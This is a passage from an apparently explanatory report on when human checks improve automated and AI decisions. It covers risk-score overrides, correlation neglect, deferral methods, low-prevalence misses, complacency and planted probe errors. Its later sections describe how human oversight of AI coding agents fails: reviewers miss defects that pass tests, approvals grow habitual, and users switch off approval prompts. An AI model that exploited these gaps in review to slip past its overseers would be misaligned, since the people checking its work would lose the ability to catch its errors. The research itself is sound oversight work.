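The best-known case of workers catching a machine's errors comes from the child-maltreatment hotline that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied. In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began showing its hotline staff a score from 1 to 20 for each referral, estimating how likely the child was to be removed from the home or reported again. If the estimated risk of removal was in the top range, the system flagged the case for investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it without investigating.

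Then some of the live database queries began returning zeros by mistake. The displayed scores were usually still close to the correct ones, but some were badly wrong, and the researchers could later recalculate the correct scores. Staff overrode wrong flags more often than flags overall, though the difference was not large. In the 2020 version of the study, De-Arteaga and colleagues report that staff chose not to investigate 34% of all flagged cases and 43% of the cases that should have had no flag.

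Staff did much better when the score was too low. Of the cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the others. The social workers who visited the families then accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15% of the rest. So the staff had found families who needed help but whose displayed scores understated their risk.

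To do this, they could use the call, which the tool did not use. They could also look up the family's records directly, which still held the history that the faulty queries had turned into zeros. The two sources protect against different failures. The call provides independent evidence about the family. The records contain much of what the tool was supposed to use, so checking them can expose a broken query but might not expose a model that weighs correct records badly.

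De-Arteaga and colleagues were more cautious in a later version of the study. Other details of a case predicted how far off its score would be, so the fault had not affected cases at random. The underestimated cases may therefore have been riskier than correctly scored ones in ways that any experienced worker would notice. They also found a hint of automation bias. Staff seemed more likely to investigate cases with a wrong flag than similar cases without one, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. But there were only 41 such cases, too few to settle the matter.

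The later version also compared decisions by race. Staff using the tool investigated 62% of referrals involving Black children and 53% of other referrals, a gap of 9 percentage points. Selecting the same total number of cases by the tool's score alone would have produced rates of 66% and 51%, a gap of 15 points. The gap was also 9 points before the tool was introduced, so staff prevented it from widening but did not reduce it. The smaller gap does not show that staff decisions were more accurate, because it is unknown what an investigation would have found in the cases they closed.

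The hotline staff look far better than the bail judges, but the two studies measured different things. The Allegheny study tested whether staff noticed miscalculated scores, which is mostly evidence about h. It did not establish how often they did harm by overruling a good recommendation, so it provides little evidence about f. The bail study measured the effect of every override, good and bad. Hotline staff might look worse by that measure, and judges might look better if a study tested them on miscalculated risk scores. Still, the call gave the staff an advantage, whereas the judges generally decided from a written report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes.

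### Counting the same evidence twice

Even accurate extra information can do harm if the person doesn't realise how much of it the machine already has. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the chance that the patient is ill is 6.5%. If both do, and their evidence is independent, the chance is 83.1%. But if both flagged the patient because of the same shadow on the same scan, the second flag adds nothing and the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who treats the AI's flag as independent evidence in that case will greatly overestimate the chance that the patient is ill.

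*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calls this mistake correlation neglect and provides the numbers for independent evidence. In its model, a person and an AI both estimate an unknown quantity, such as the price a house will fetch. Each has a set of cues, which are separate, equally reliable pieces of evidence. The person sees the AI's estimate but not the cues behind it. The overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the person already had.

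An ideal reasoner knows how much her cues overlap with the AI's and discounts its estimate accordingly. She can never do worse than the AI alone, because she could repeat its answer, and she does better if she has even one cue the AI lacks. A person with correlation neglect knows how reliable the AI is but combines its estimate with her own as if they had no cues in common, so she counts every shared cue twice.

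Suppose an estate agent has four cues about a house, and general knowledge of the market is worth one more cue to anyone. Software that uses n cues has an expected squared error of 1/(1 + n), in arbitrary units, and the agent alone has an error of 0.200. If she double-counts the cues she shares with the software, her error is 1/T + 2s/T², where s is the number of shared cues and T is one plus the number of her cues plus the number of the software's. In the table, she always shares a quarter of the software's cues.

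| Software's cues | Shared with the agent | Known only to the agent | Error of software alone | Error of agent who double-counts | Error of ideal agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.200 | 0.136 | 0.135 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 0.111 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
| 12 | 3 | 1 | 0.077 | 0.080 | 0.075 |

With weak software, the agent adds three new cues and counts one twice, so she helps a lot. With the strongest software in the table, she adds one new cue and counts three twice, and the seller would do better to ignore her. An ideal agent would still help slightly in that case, because one of her cues is new to the software. If the software had 16 cues, it would have all four of hers, and even an ideal agent would add nothing.

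In this example, the software alone becomes the better choice when it has more than about 10.7 cues. That threshold falls to about 6.2 cues if the agent shares half of the software's evidence, and rises to about 23 if she shares a tenth. When the overlap is above half, weak software can make her perform worse than she would alone. When it is above 90%, the agent using the software is never the best option, whatever the software's skill.

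Amin and colleagues argue that overlap should stay roughly constant as AI improves, as long as the AI draws on the same pool of evidence. New sensors or records would change that pool. They conclude that if AI keeps improving and people keep using it in the same way, it will eventually do better alone. This follows from their assumptions, one of which is that people never learn, and Berger and colleagues' findings give some reason to doubt it. The model also assumes that every cue is genuine evidence of the same quality, so it leaves out broken database queries and sudden changes that make the machine's cues misleading while the person's remain good.

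There is some evidence that people make this mistake. Amin and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists combined an AI's predictions with their own evidence imperfectly, and in some circumstances made worse diagnoses with the AI than without it. According to Angelova and colleagues, the same experiment found that the AI's predictions didn't help on average unless the radiologists also had contextual information about the patient. This fits the idea that a doctor can add most when she knows something beyond what the image shows.

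### What can be known in advance

An organisation can find out whether the person or the machine is better alone by testing both on the same past cases, if it knows the right answers. It can check whether the person has separate information by listing what the machine uses and what the person can see, then comparing the lists. In Allegheny, the list for staff would have included the call, and Petrov could ask whether ground radar confirmed the satellite warning. A doctor who sees only the scan the software uses would have no separate information. Measuring overlap precisely is harder, and Amin and colleagues leave it to future research.

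Access to extra information is not enough. All 62 judges had it, but only about a tenth of them made better decisions than the algorithm. Job titles and experience did little to identify those judges, and past results were more useful. When Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, performance relative to the algorithm in one half predicted performance in the other, with a correlation of 0.64 after they allowed for noise. The best evidence that a person's private knowledge is useful is therefore how her decisions turned out when she acted on it.

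Such a record takes a long time to build. With more than three years of cases, the researchers could estimate what share of judges beat the algorithm, but most of their estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify reliably which ones did. A pharmacy that plants known errors can learn faster than a court that has to wait to see whether defendants are rearrested. For rare emergencies there may be no record at all, in which case a rule-maker can check only that the person has a separate source of evidence and knows how to read it.

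A good record of catching errors can go out of date. The Allegheny staff had learned to read case files before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues say it is unclear whether people hired afterwards would catch the same errors. New staff who rely on the score from their first day may have the same access to the call and the records but less practice using them.

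## Novelty and distribution shift

A checker's record best predicts her performance on cases like those she has already handled, but people often want a human check for the cases nobody planned for. They argue that automation makes more mistakes on cases unlike those it was built or trained for, while people can reason about an unfamiliar case from general knowledge of the world. A person should therefore improve the result when a case is new. In terms of the gain formula, they expect novelty to raise p while h stays fairly high and f stays low.

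### Broken legs

The classic example comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. A sociologist uses an equation based on a professor's age, academic field and introversion score to calculate a 90% probability that he will go to the cinema tonight. The family doctor then mentions that the professor has just broken his leg, so a sensible sociologist would abandon the equation's prediction.

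The broken-leg example is convincing because every detail favours the person over the equation. A doctor has confirmed the break, and that fact is almost enough by itself to answer the question. Broken legs are so rare that the equation's author had little chance of learning their effect from data, yet everyone understands how one affects plans for an evening out. A judge's hunch, based on a defendant's manner, that he will miss his court date may feel just as compelling, but it has none of these advantages.

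In a 1989 review in *Science*, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a statistical prediction find too many exceptions, and that more of their changes are wrong than right. Even someone who is good at spotting exceptions can do this, like the pharmacist checking software that rarely errs. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 cases are real exceptions, and that the machine is wrong only on those. A checker who recognises 90 of them but also mistakes 5% of the ordinary cases for exceptions will make 90 correct changes and 495 wrong ones, so only about 15% of her overrides are correct.

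### New to the machine, new to the person

A case can be new to the machine, to the person, to both or to neither. The hospital pharmacy can supply an example of each:

| | Familiar or intelligible to the pharmacist | New and puzzling to the pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar to the software** | A common antibiotic. The value of her check depends on her skill and independent evidence. | A standard children's dose, checked by a pharmacist who has only treated adults. Her overrides will mostly do harm. |
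| **New to the software** | A shortage has forced the hospital to stock tablets of twice the usual strength. She knows this and halves the number of tablets. | A new drug reacts badly with an old one, and nobody has recorded it yet. The software is wrong, but she has no reason to object. |

The argument from novelty works only for the double-strength tablets. She doesn't need to have seen a shortage before, as long as she can work out what it means for the dose. With the unrecorded drug reaction, p has risen, but h may be close to zero.

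In some cases that are new to both the machine and the person, the person can still tell that something is wrong. That may be enough to stop the process but not to take it over. In 1983, a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for missile launches, and Petrov could doubt the warning without knowing its cause. The crew in the first 737 MAX crash, however, had to control an aircraft with a new flight-control function that nobody had told them about. A situation can also become unfamiliar to someone who once knew it well if a machine has handled it for years.

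### Merchants who overruled the software

Some evidence from ordinary business supports the argument. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a car-parts retailer whose software recommended which products individual stores should stop carrying. The retailer's merchants, who manage its product range, could normally overrule the software. For each of about 4,400 products, the retailer followed the software in a randomly chosen 15% of the affected stores and the merchant's decision in the other 85%.

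The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. Merchants earned more than the software would have on products whose sales were still growing, but less on mature and declining products.

Chen, Hu and Li (2022) note in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* that a product in its growth stage has little sales history, so the software had less to learn from. A merchant, however, might know that a recent car model is about to reach the age at which its brake pads wear out. The results could also reflect a general reluctance to drop products, since every override in this experiment kept a product that the software would have dropped. Merchants with that reluctance would have seemed to judge well only when a product's sales were rising, even if they had no skill at judging individual products. If that is what happened, the retailer could do as well by setting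 the software never to drop a product in its growth stage.

Chen and colleagues built a mathematical model of how long a person's advantage should last. In their example, pricing software recommends $5.10 for a gallon of petrol, but the station manager caps the price at $5.00 because the station around the corner charges $4.80. The manager's station charges whichever is lower, the software's price or the cap. If the software gets closer to the best price as it receives more data, and the manager's cap does not improve, the cap will usually provide no benefit eventually.

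They find three exceptions, all problems that more data of the same kind won't fix. The software may lack a relevant fact, such as a competitor's price. It may assume the wrong kind of relationship, such as a straight-line link between price and demand. Or its data may be corrupted, as when the Allegheny hotline's database queries returned zeros. A retailer should therefore expect merchants to lose their advantage on a new product as its sales history grows, while a manager who can see a competitor's price at the station around the corner may keep her advantage for years.

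### Experiments with unfamiliar cases

Most studies of human-AI decisions test the AI on cases drawn from the same pool as its training data. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, argue that this overstates the AI's performance and gives people little opportunity to help. They created out-of-distribution cases, which differ systematically from the training data, for three tasks. In two of them, participants predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release or would reoffend within two years. The AI was trained only on defendants older than their mid-twenties, and half the test cases involved younger defendants. In the third, participants guessed someone's profession from an online biography, and the AI was trained only on the longer biographies.

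Each task had 1,296 participants recruited online, who judged ten cases of the familiar type and ten of the new type. People and the AI achieved the following accuracy when working separately:

| Task | People, familiar type | AI, familiar type | People, new type | AI, new type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking pretrial terms | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
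| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

The AI did worse on the new cases in all three tasks, as the argument predicts. Liu and colleagues looked for ways to split the data that would make the drop large, so its size is not typical. People's accuracy also fell by about five points on the younger defendants. The participants' training had no cutoff at age 25, so younger defendants were probably harder for anyone to predict. Guessing would have been right half the time in the two tasks about defendants, so neither the people nor the AI had much to contribute.

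On familiar cases, people working with the AI's help did worse than the AI alone in every task. The gap was smaller on new cases, but no version of the human-AI combination beat the AI by a statistically significant margin. Some versions did slightly better than the AI in the two tasks about defendants, while every version did worse in the task about biographies.

An AI can lose a good deal of accuracy on unfamiliar cases and still be more accurate than people. For the short biographies, a rule that sent every new type of case to a person would have replaced an AI that was right 76.6% of the time with people who were right 68.4% of the time.

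These participants were not judges, and the AI was a simple linear model. The cases were also only mildly new, since a defendant being 23 is not a rare, decisive fact like the one in the broken-leg example. A more drastic change might favour people more, or it might reduce their accuracy too.

People and models together sometimes outperform either alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with advice from a language model scored about 10% higher than the better of people and the model working separately. The people and the model both had the output of a conventional ordering algorithm as well. The result is an average over three inventory problems, so it doesn't show whether unfamiliar demand patterns caused the improvement.

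Past cases can show how much weight to give the person and how much to give the AI, but those weights may not suit new cases. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tested this by fitting a formula that combined human and AI estimates on some topics, then applying it to a topic left out of the fitting. The formula transferred without any loss on some forecasting questions, but on others the relationship between human and AI estimates changed a lot between topics, and the paper concludes that such changes are difficult to anticipate. An organisation that has carefully measured whether people or AI do better at its usual work may therefore know little about which will do better at something new.

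Automation bias can also make a person get a case wrong that she would have got right alone. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports that misleading AI advice reduced accuracy from a baseline of 51% to 34% among non-experts in an art task, and from 51% to 44% in a task for dermatology professionals. In the art task, participants who did better against misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was correct. At least some of their resistance was therefore probably a general reluctance to follow the AI, which raises h and f together. Showing a person the machine's answer to a case it can't handle may lose the benefit of the general knowledge she was there to provide.

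### Noticing that a case is new

Someone or something has to notice that a case is new before anyone can treat it differently. Many systems leave this to the machine, which decides the cases it is confident about and defers the others to a person. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes one careful way to do this, called conformal prediction. With invented numbers for software that diagnoses scans, it could work like this:

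1. Collect past scans with known diagnoses that the software did not train on, and choose an acceptable failure rate, say 10%.
2. Record the probability that the software assigned to the correct diagnosis on each scan. Find the cutoff that 90% of these probabilities reach. Suppose it is 0.2.
3. For a new scan, list every diagnosis to which the software assigns a probability of at least 0.2.
4. If the list contains exactly one diagnosis, accept it. Otherwise, send the scan to a doctor, chosen by how well each doctor has done on similar cases.

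On average, the list will include the correct diagnosis at least about 90% of the time. But this guarantee assumes that the new scans are exchangeable with the old ones, which roughly means that their order carries no information. If the hospital buys a different scanner, that assumption may fail, and the guarantee would no longer hold. So the method is least dependable when the scans change, which is when people most want a machine to refer cases to a human.

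A model's confidence can even rise as cases become less like its training data. Imagine software that distinguishes oranges from melons by diameter. At 12 cm it gives each a probability of 50%, and the odds of a melon multiply by about 2.7 with every extra centimetre. It gives a 15 cm melon a 95% probability of being a melon, and a 22 cm football a 99.995% probability. The software has no category for footballs, and its confidence measures how far an object's diameter is from the 12 cm boundary, not how closely the object resembles any fruit in the training data. More complex models can fail in the same way.

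Designers can instead train a system to decide when to defer to a person, but what it learns may not work under new conditions either. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) tested such systems on images with added blur or noise. Lowering the penalty for deferral sometimes led one system to refer fewer cases to people, when it should have referred more. Another system performed poorly on noisy images.

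Even when low confidence identifies difficult cases, people may find them difficult too. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini, a small general-purpose model from OpenAI, answer each of 1,886 questions 20 times. They took its most common answer and its average reported confidence. They used questions with known answers to convert that confidence into a more realistic probability and to choose the cutoff below which a human answer would replace the model's.

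This raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance in this study. The model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence was a poor guide to which questions those were. On questions about spotting deception, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The questions on which the model was least confident were mostly hard for both, with unaided people answering 28.4% correctly and the model 37.7%. The participants were not experts, and specialists might have done much better on the science questions.

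Deferral also depends on the person being as reliable as the system assumes. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) points out that most methods treat human accuracy as fixed, although it changes with fatigue and other conditions. The paper's system uses a person's recent results to decide whether to defer to her, and it did better than earlier methods in tests on images, medical diagnosis and hate speech. This would help when a radiologist is tired, but less when she sees the first case of a new disease, because her recent results are all about other diseases.

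A person can sometimes notice what an automated system misses. For example, a pharmacist may know about a tablet shortage because someone told her, but she may also see a shortage where there isn't one. Under a rule to involve a person when the situation is new, whichever person or system happens to notice something unusual must judge on the spot whether the situation is new.

A better trigger would be something people can observe in advance, such as a product with less than a year of sales, a patient younger than anyone in the training data, or a scanner that is new to the software. The organisation can then test whether its staff are better at those cases. It will still miss novelties that nobody thought to list, and for those it needs people with a separate source of evidence and a safe way to stop the process.

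### General-purpose AI and the second premise

Meehl's equation could not account for the professor's broken leg because it had no input for one. A general-purpose language model can read the doctor's report and infer that the professor will stay at home. Interpreting an unusual fact no longer requires a person if someone can describe the fact in words. But someone may still have to discover and report it, so a person's independent evidence is a stronger reason to keep them involved than their general knowledge.

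Xu and colleagues' results give this some support. Their questions covered long documents, specialist knowledge, factual research and deception, and GPT-5-mini beat the majority answer of their participants by 19 percentage points overall. People did better on only one of the eight sets of questions in the main comparison, by one question out of 60. Much stronger models than GPT-5-mini now exist. But many of the questions came from public collections that the model may have encountered in training. If so, the 19-point lead partly reflects familiarity, and the comparison is weaker evidence of how the model would handle something new.

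Stronger models may also be better at handing over control. In *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model and a person shared a small maze, and each had a marker to move towards the same target. On each turn, the model either moved its own marker or gave the move to the person. Three models that could solve the maze almost perfectly alone, including OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, gave the person about 80% of opening moves when the person's route was shorter, and almost none otherwise. A fourth model, which solved only 22% of mazes alone, involved the person regardless of whose route was shorter.

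This was a small test, in which four of the researchers played all the human parts. The models also received a complete map, which let them calculate who was closer. Unfamiliar cases rarely come with that information. The fourth model's behaviour is a reason for caution, because a strong model may behave the same way when a task is strange enough. If a model needs to be competent at a task to hand it over well, it could lose that ability just as it starts making more mistakes.

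General-purpose models also make a novelty rule harder to write. The car-parts retailer could see which products had little sales history, and Liu and colleagues knew that their AI's training data included no 23-year-olds. Few people outside the company that trained a large language model know what its training data contained, so a hospital that uses one may have no list of training cases to compare a new patient against.

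## How often the automation errs

A hospital that can't tell which patients are new to its software can still estimate how often the software is wrong, if it eventually learns of the mistakes. When the error rate is high, a checker has more errors to catch and tends to catch a larger share of them. Improving the software can therefore weaken the case for a human check in two ways.

The examples so far assume that the pharmacist catches 60% of wrong doses, however rare they are. Suppose her catch rate falls to 30% when the software's error rate falls from 5% to 0.5%. The software then makes a tenth as many errors, but she corrects only a twentieth as many, 15 in 10,000 prescriptions instead of 300. Patients are still better off, because she misses 35 wrong doses instead of 200, but her check is harder to justify. If changing a correct dose does as much harm as missing a wrong one, and review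 costs nothing, her check breaks even at an error rate of 6.25%, compared with 3.2% when she caught 60%.

Her false override rate may fall too, depending on why she misses more. If she simply looks less carefully, she may still overturn as many right doses as before. If she has become more reluctant to object, she will overturn fewer. Under the earlier assumption of two bell curves of equal width, a pharmacist of the same skill who catches 30% of wrong doses would overturn only about 0.23% of right ones. Here are the results for 10,000 prescriptions at an error rate of 0.5%:

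| | h = 0.6, f = 0.02 | Less careful: h = 0.3, f = 0.02 | More reluctant: h = 0.3, f = 0.0023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong doses she corrects | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Right doses she overturns | 199 | 199 | 23 |
| Gain per prescription, equal costs | −0.017 | −0.018 | −0.001 |
| Gain if a missed wrong dose is 100 times as bad | +0.280 | +0.130 | +0.148 |

If objecting to a correct dose is as bad as missing a wrong one, a pharmacist who becomes more reluctant to object does much less harm than before. If missing a wrong dose is far worse, her check loses about half its value, whatever the reason she catches a smaller share of them.

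### Searching for rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005 that people searching pictures for a target are much more likely to miss it when few of the pictures contain one. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) states that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when a tenth of the pictures or fewer contain one. In the paper's own experiment, 141 students looked for a letter T among misaligned Ls. Each student's score was the percentage of Ts they found minus the percentage of false alarms. The average score was 56 when half the displays contained a T and 40 when a tenth did.

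Professionals miss rare targets too. Peltier and Becker cite miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for airport baggage screeners. Those figures don't show how many of the misses are due to rarity, since a well-hidden weapon may be hard to spot even if weapons were common. The laboratory comparisons are better evidence of rarity's effect, because the same people do the same task when targets are rare and when they are common.

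People who rarely find a target seem to stop searching sooner and to demand stronger evidence before reporting one. Researchers have found signs of both effects, and the pharmacy table suggests why it would be useful to know which matters more.

People may miss rare errors even when those errors could kill someone. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, analysed experiments in which drivers watched dashcam clips lasting a third of a second and reported whether they needed to react at once. Drivers missed even the most dangerous quarter of hazards at least twice as often when 4% of clips contained a hazard as when 50% did. In another of the experiments, telling half the participants about this low-prevalence effect beforehand made no difference.

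The effect was smaller when participants did not learn whether each answer was right. Many people who check automated decisions get little feedback, so the effect may be weaker for them than the laboratory figures suggest. Song and Wolfe also discuss the opposite tendency, which other researchers have found when people get no feedback. As clear examples become rare, people start to count milder ones. A checker who did this would object to harmless oddities and so raise her false override rate.

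A majority vote among several checkers may not help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, a 2026 field study, found that in one experiment people labelling images individually missed more than half of the targets at 10% prevalence, and that combining their judgments raised the miss rate. If three people each miss 55% of errors independently, a majority of them will miss about 57%. Acting on any single objection would catch more errors, but it would also mean acting on every checker's false alarms.

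In visual search, as in checking automated decisions, the right response to most cases is to do nothing. But a student looking for a T knows exactly what it looks like, while a pharmacist checking a dose has to work out whether it suits the patient, and the software has already given her an answer. The low-prevalence effect is therefore a good reason to expect h to fall as automation improves, but a poor guide to how far it will fall in a particular job.

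### Watching a machine that seldom fails

*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh in which non-pilots used a flight simulator with three tasks: keeping a marker on target, managing fuel and watching the engine instruments for faults. Participants detected more than 70% of the faults when they watched the instruments without automation. They detected far fewer when automation monitored the instruments and they had to catch its failures while doing the other two tasks by hand. The decline disappeared when supervising the automation was their only task.

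The automation's reliability also affected how well people monitored it. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) reports that people with several tasks were most complacent (monitored too little) when the automation's reliability was both high and constant. In another experiment the paper cites, people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people doing the task by hand. Eye-tracking studies suggest that complacent operators look less often at the automated task. Moving the task to the centre of the screen did not prevent complacency.

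This behaviour may be quite sensible. An operator with two jobs that only she can do, and a third that a machine almost always does well, has good reason to spend most of her attention on the first two. Checking the machine then takes little of her effort, but she catches few of its errors. An employer who wants her to catch more could take away her other work, but would then be paying someone only to watch the machine.

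People watching for rare errors might not stay good at catching them for long. Gouraud and colleagues cite research in which people got worse at spotting infrequent signals over time, and a simulator study in which pilots' minds wandered more at higher levels of automation when they had nothing to do. They also mention systems that fail about once in 10 million hours of use. Someone who supervised such a system for 2,000 hours a year over 40 years would have less than a 1% chance of ever seeing it fail.

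Reliability has another drawback, which Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. Operators keep their skills by doing routine work. Automation takes over that work and leaves them whatever it can't handle, so the better it performs, the less practice they have had when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents, software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

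Her argument is about skill rather than attention. Operators who are alert and see a failure at once may still respond badly because they haven't done the job themselves for a year. This loss of skill should matter more when they have to take over than when they only have to press a stop button. Better alarms would not restore their skill, but regular manual work or simulator practice might.

### Planting errors on purpose

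Researchers have had little success in making people better at finding rare targets. Peltier and Becker list attempts such as forcing people to respond more slowly, having two people search together, and showing half the display a second before the rest. Another research team eliminated the low-prevalence effect by asking people to pick the item that looked most like the target, but people then picked something even when no target was there. When a later study also asked people whether the item they picked was a target, the effect returned.

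A more promising method is to plant errors for the checker to find. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested it in four experiments. The first had 102 student participants, who searched for a T among misaligned Ls:

1. In the control condition, each student judged 250 displays, of which 10% contained a T, and received no feedback.
2. In the experimental condition, the same student judged another 250 such displays plus 50 extra ones, each followed by feedback showing whether there had been a T and where it was.
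3. For 50 students, all the extra displays contained a T and were scattered at random among the others. For the other 52, the extra displays came together halfway through, and half of them contained a T.
4. The researchers compared only the 250 ordinary displays, so finding a planted T didn't count.

Students found more of the real targets with either method of planting, and the two methods did not differ significantly. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. In two later experiments, which scattered the planted targets, the share of real targets found rose from 68.0% to 75.6% in one and from 68.7% to 74.4% in the other.

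These gains are useful, but the students still missed about a quarter of the targets, and the gains required many planted targets. Scattering 50 planted Ts among 250 displays, 25 of which already had a T, raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%.

The benefit also depended on which targets the researchers planted. In the second experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O. When every planted target was a T, students found more of the real Ts but no more of the real Os. Eye-tracking in the third experiment showed that students tended to look first at shapes resembling the target planted more often, which helps explain this result. In the fourth experiment, planting targets helped even without feedback, though mainly for the target planted more often. Becker and colleagues conclude that planted targets help mostly by making people expect that kind of target.

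Planting misplaced decimal points might help the pharmacist spot that error without helping her spot doses that are wrong for a patient with kidney disease. The hospital can plant only errors that someone has thought of, so the method helps least with new kinds of error. Planting a wider variety of errors might make her more alert to errors in general, but Becker and colleagues used simple letters and did not settle that question.

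Airports already use a version of this method, called threat-image projection. The X-ray machine adds a fake gun or bomb to the image of a real bag, and a screener who spots it learns immediately that it was a test. Many countries require the system, and screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take more training. Becker and colleagues cite research that found higher detection rates at airports that had adopted it than at those that had not. They also note that the performance data are classified, so outsiders can't tell how well the planted images match the threats screeners actually face.

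Planting errors could do more harm than good. To raise the apparent error rate from 0.5% back to 5%, the hospital would have to mix about 474 fake prescriptions with wrong doses into 10,000 real ones. If this raised the pharmacist's catch rate from 0.3 back to 0.6, she would correct 15 more real errors. She would also miss about 190 planted ones, so the hospital would need a reliable way to stop those before they reached a patient.

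She might also start overturning more right doses. If planting only made the more reluctant pharmacist in the table as willing to object as she used to be, she would correct 15 more wrong doses but overturn 176 more right ones. Planting would then be worthwhile only if a missed wrong dose were more than about 12 times as bad as a false override. Becker and colleagues found no increase in false alarms, but their task produced so few that an increase would have been hard to detect. Peltier and Becker report that in an earlier experiment by Wolfe's team, bursts of common targets increased both hits and false alarms.

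Employers could also select better checkers. In a study that Peltier and Becker cite, eight of 40 people found every rare target and three found none. In their own experiment, five measures, including visual memory, sustained attention and introversion, together accounted for more than half the variation in how well people found rare targets. The best single predictor was performance when targets were common. An employer can measure that in minutes, while testing people on targets as rare as tumours in cancer screening would take thousands of cases.

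### People reviewing AI agents

Programmers increasingly ask AI agents to write code and then check the result. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people who each completed six small programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it was wrong and failed an automatic test, with a comment explaining the problem. In the other two it was wrong but passed the test, and participants had been told the test covered only basic functions.

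Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there were results, about 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, but people with more experience of AI agents did no better than others. Time spent on a task was a much better guide than confidence to whether the defect had been fixed. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't.

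The agent's code was wrong in two-thirds of the tasks, so the rarity of errors can't explain why people caught so few. The code's passing the test seems to have reassured people, even though they knew the test's limits. People reviewing a much more reliable agent might do even worse, though professionals checking code they know well might do better. The study did not report how often people damaged correct code, so it gives evidence on h but not f.

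One result suggests that alertness can fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. However, only six people contributed to the second figure, and fix rates did not differ overall between silent defects that came before a visible failure and those that came after. Another study would need to repeat the result before anyone relied on it. Participants did improve between rounds, fixing 28% of silent defects in the first and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier solutions performed.

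Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for a similar decline in ordinary work. They followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) from AI agents, using 11,429 reviews over about seven months. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of their reviews. Approval of pull requests written by people fell over the same months, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient in general.

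The study's figures fit either habit or justified trust, because it did not measure the quality of the code. Yu and colleagues think habit is the better explanation, because reviewers who approved more also commented less. But reviewers would also have had fewer faults to comment on if the agents' code had improved, and all four main agents received updates during 2025.

The same problem affects approval rates for an agent's actions, such as the very high rate that Anthropic reported for its coding tool. Users might approve nearly everything because nearly everything is safe, or because they have stopped reading. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a wish to keep the work moving. To judge whether the approvals do any good, an organisation needs to know how many of the rejected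 actions and how many of the approved ones were harmful.

Some users give up on approvals. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A user who reads every such prompt carefully may still be unable to tell which commands are dangerous, so her catch rate could be low even if she never got tired.

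It is unclear how far older research on attention applies here. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that nearly all its evidence about oversight predates agents that could work on long tasks, and that researchers have rarely tested whether findings about reviewing suggestions also hold for autonomous actions.

### Errors that come in clusters

Automation can be far less reliable in some groups of cases than its average error rate suggests. Suppose 40 of the pharmacy software's 50 errors happen on one afternoon, after a faulty update, when it handles 200 prescriptions. It is wrong 20% of the time that afternoon and about 0.1% of the time otherwise. At the original catch and false override rates, the pharmacist would correct 24 wrong doses that afternoon and spoil about three right ones. Over the rest of the period, she would correct six and spoil about 196.

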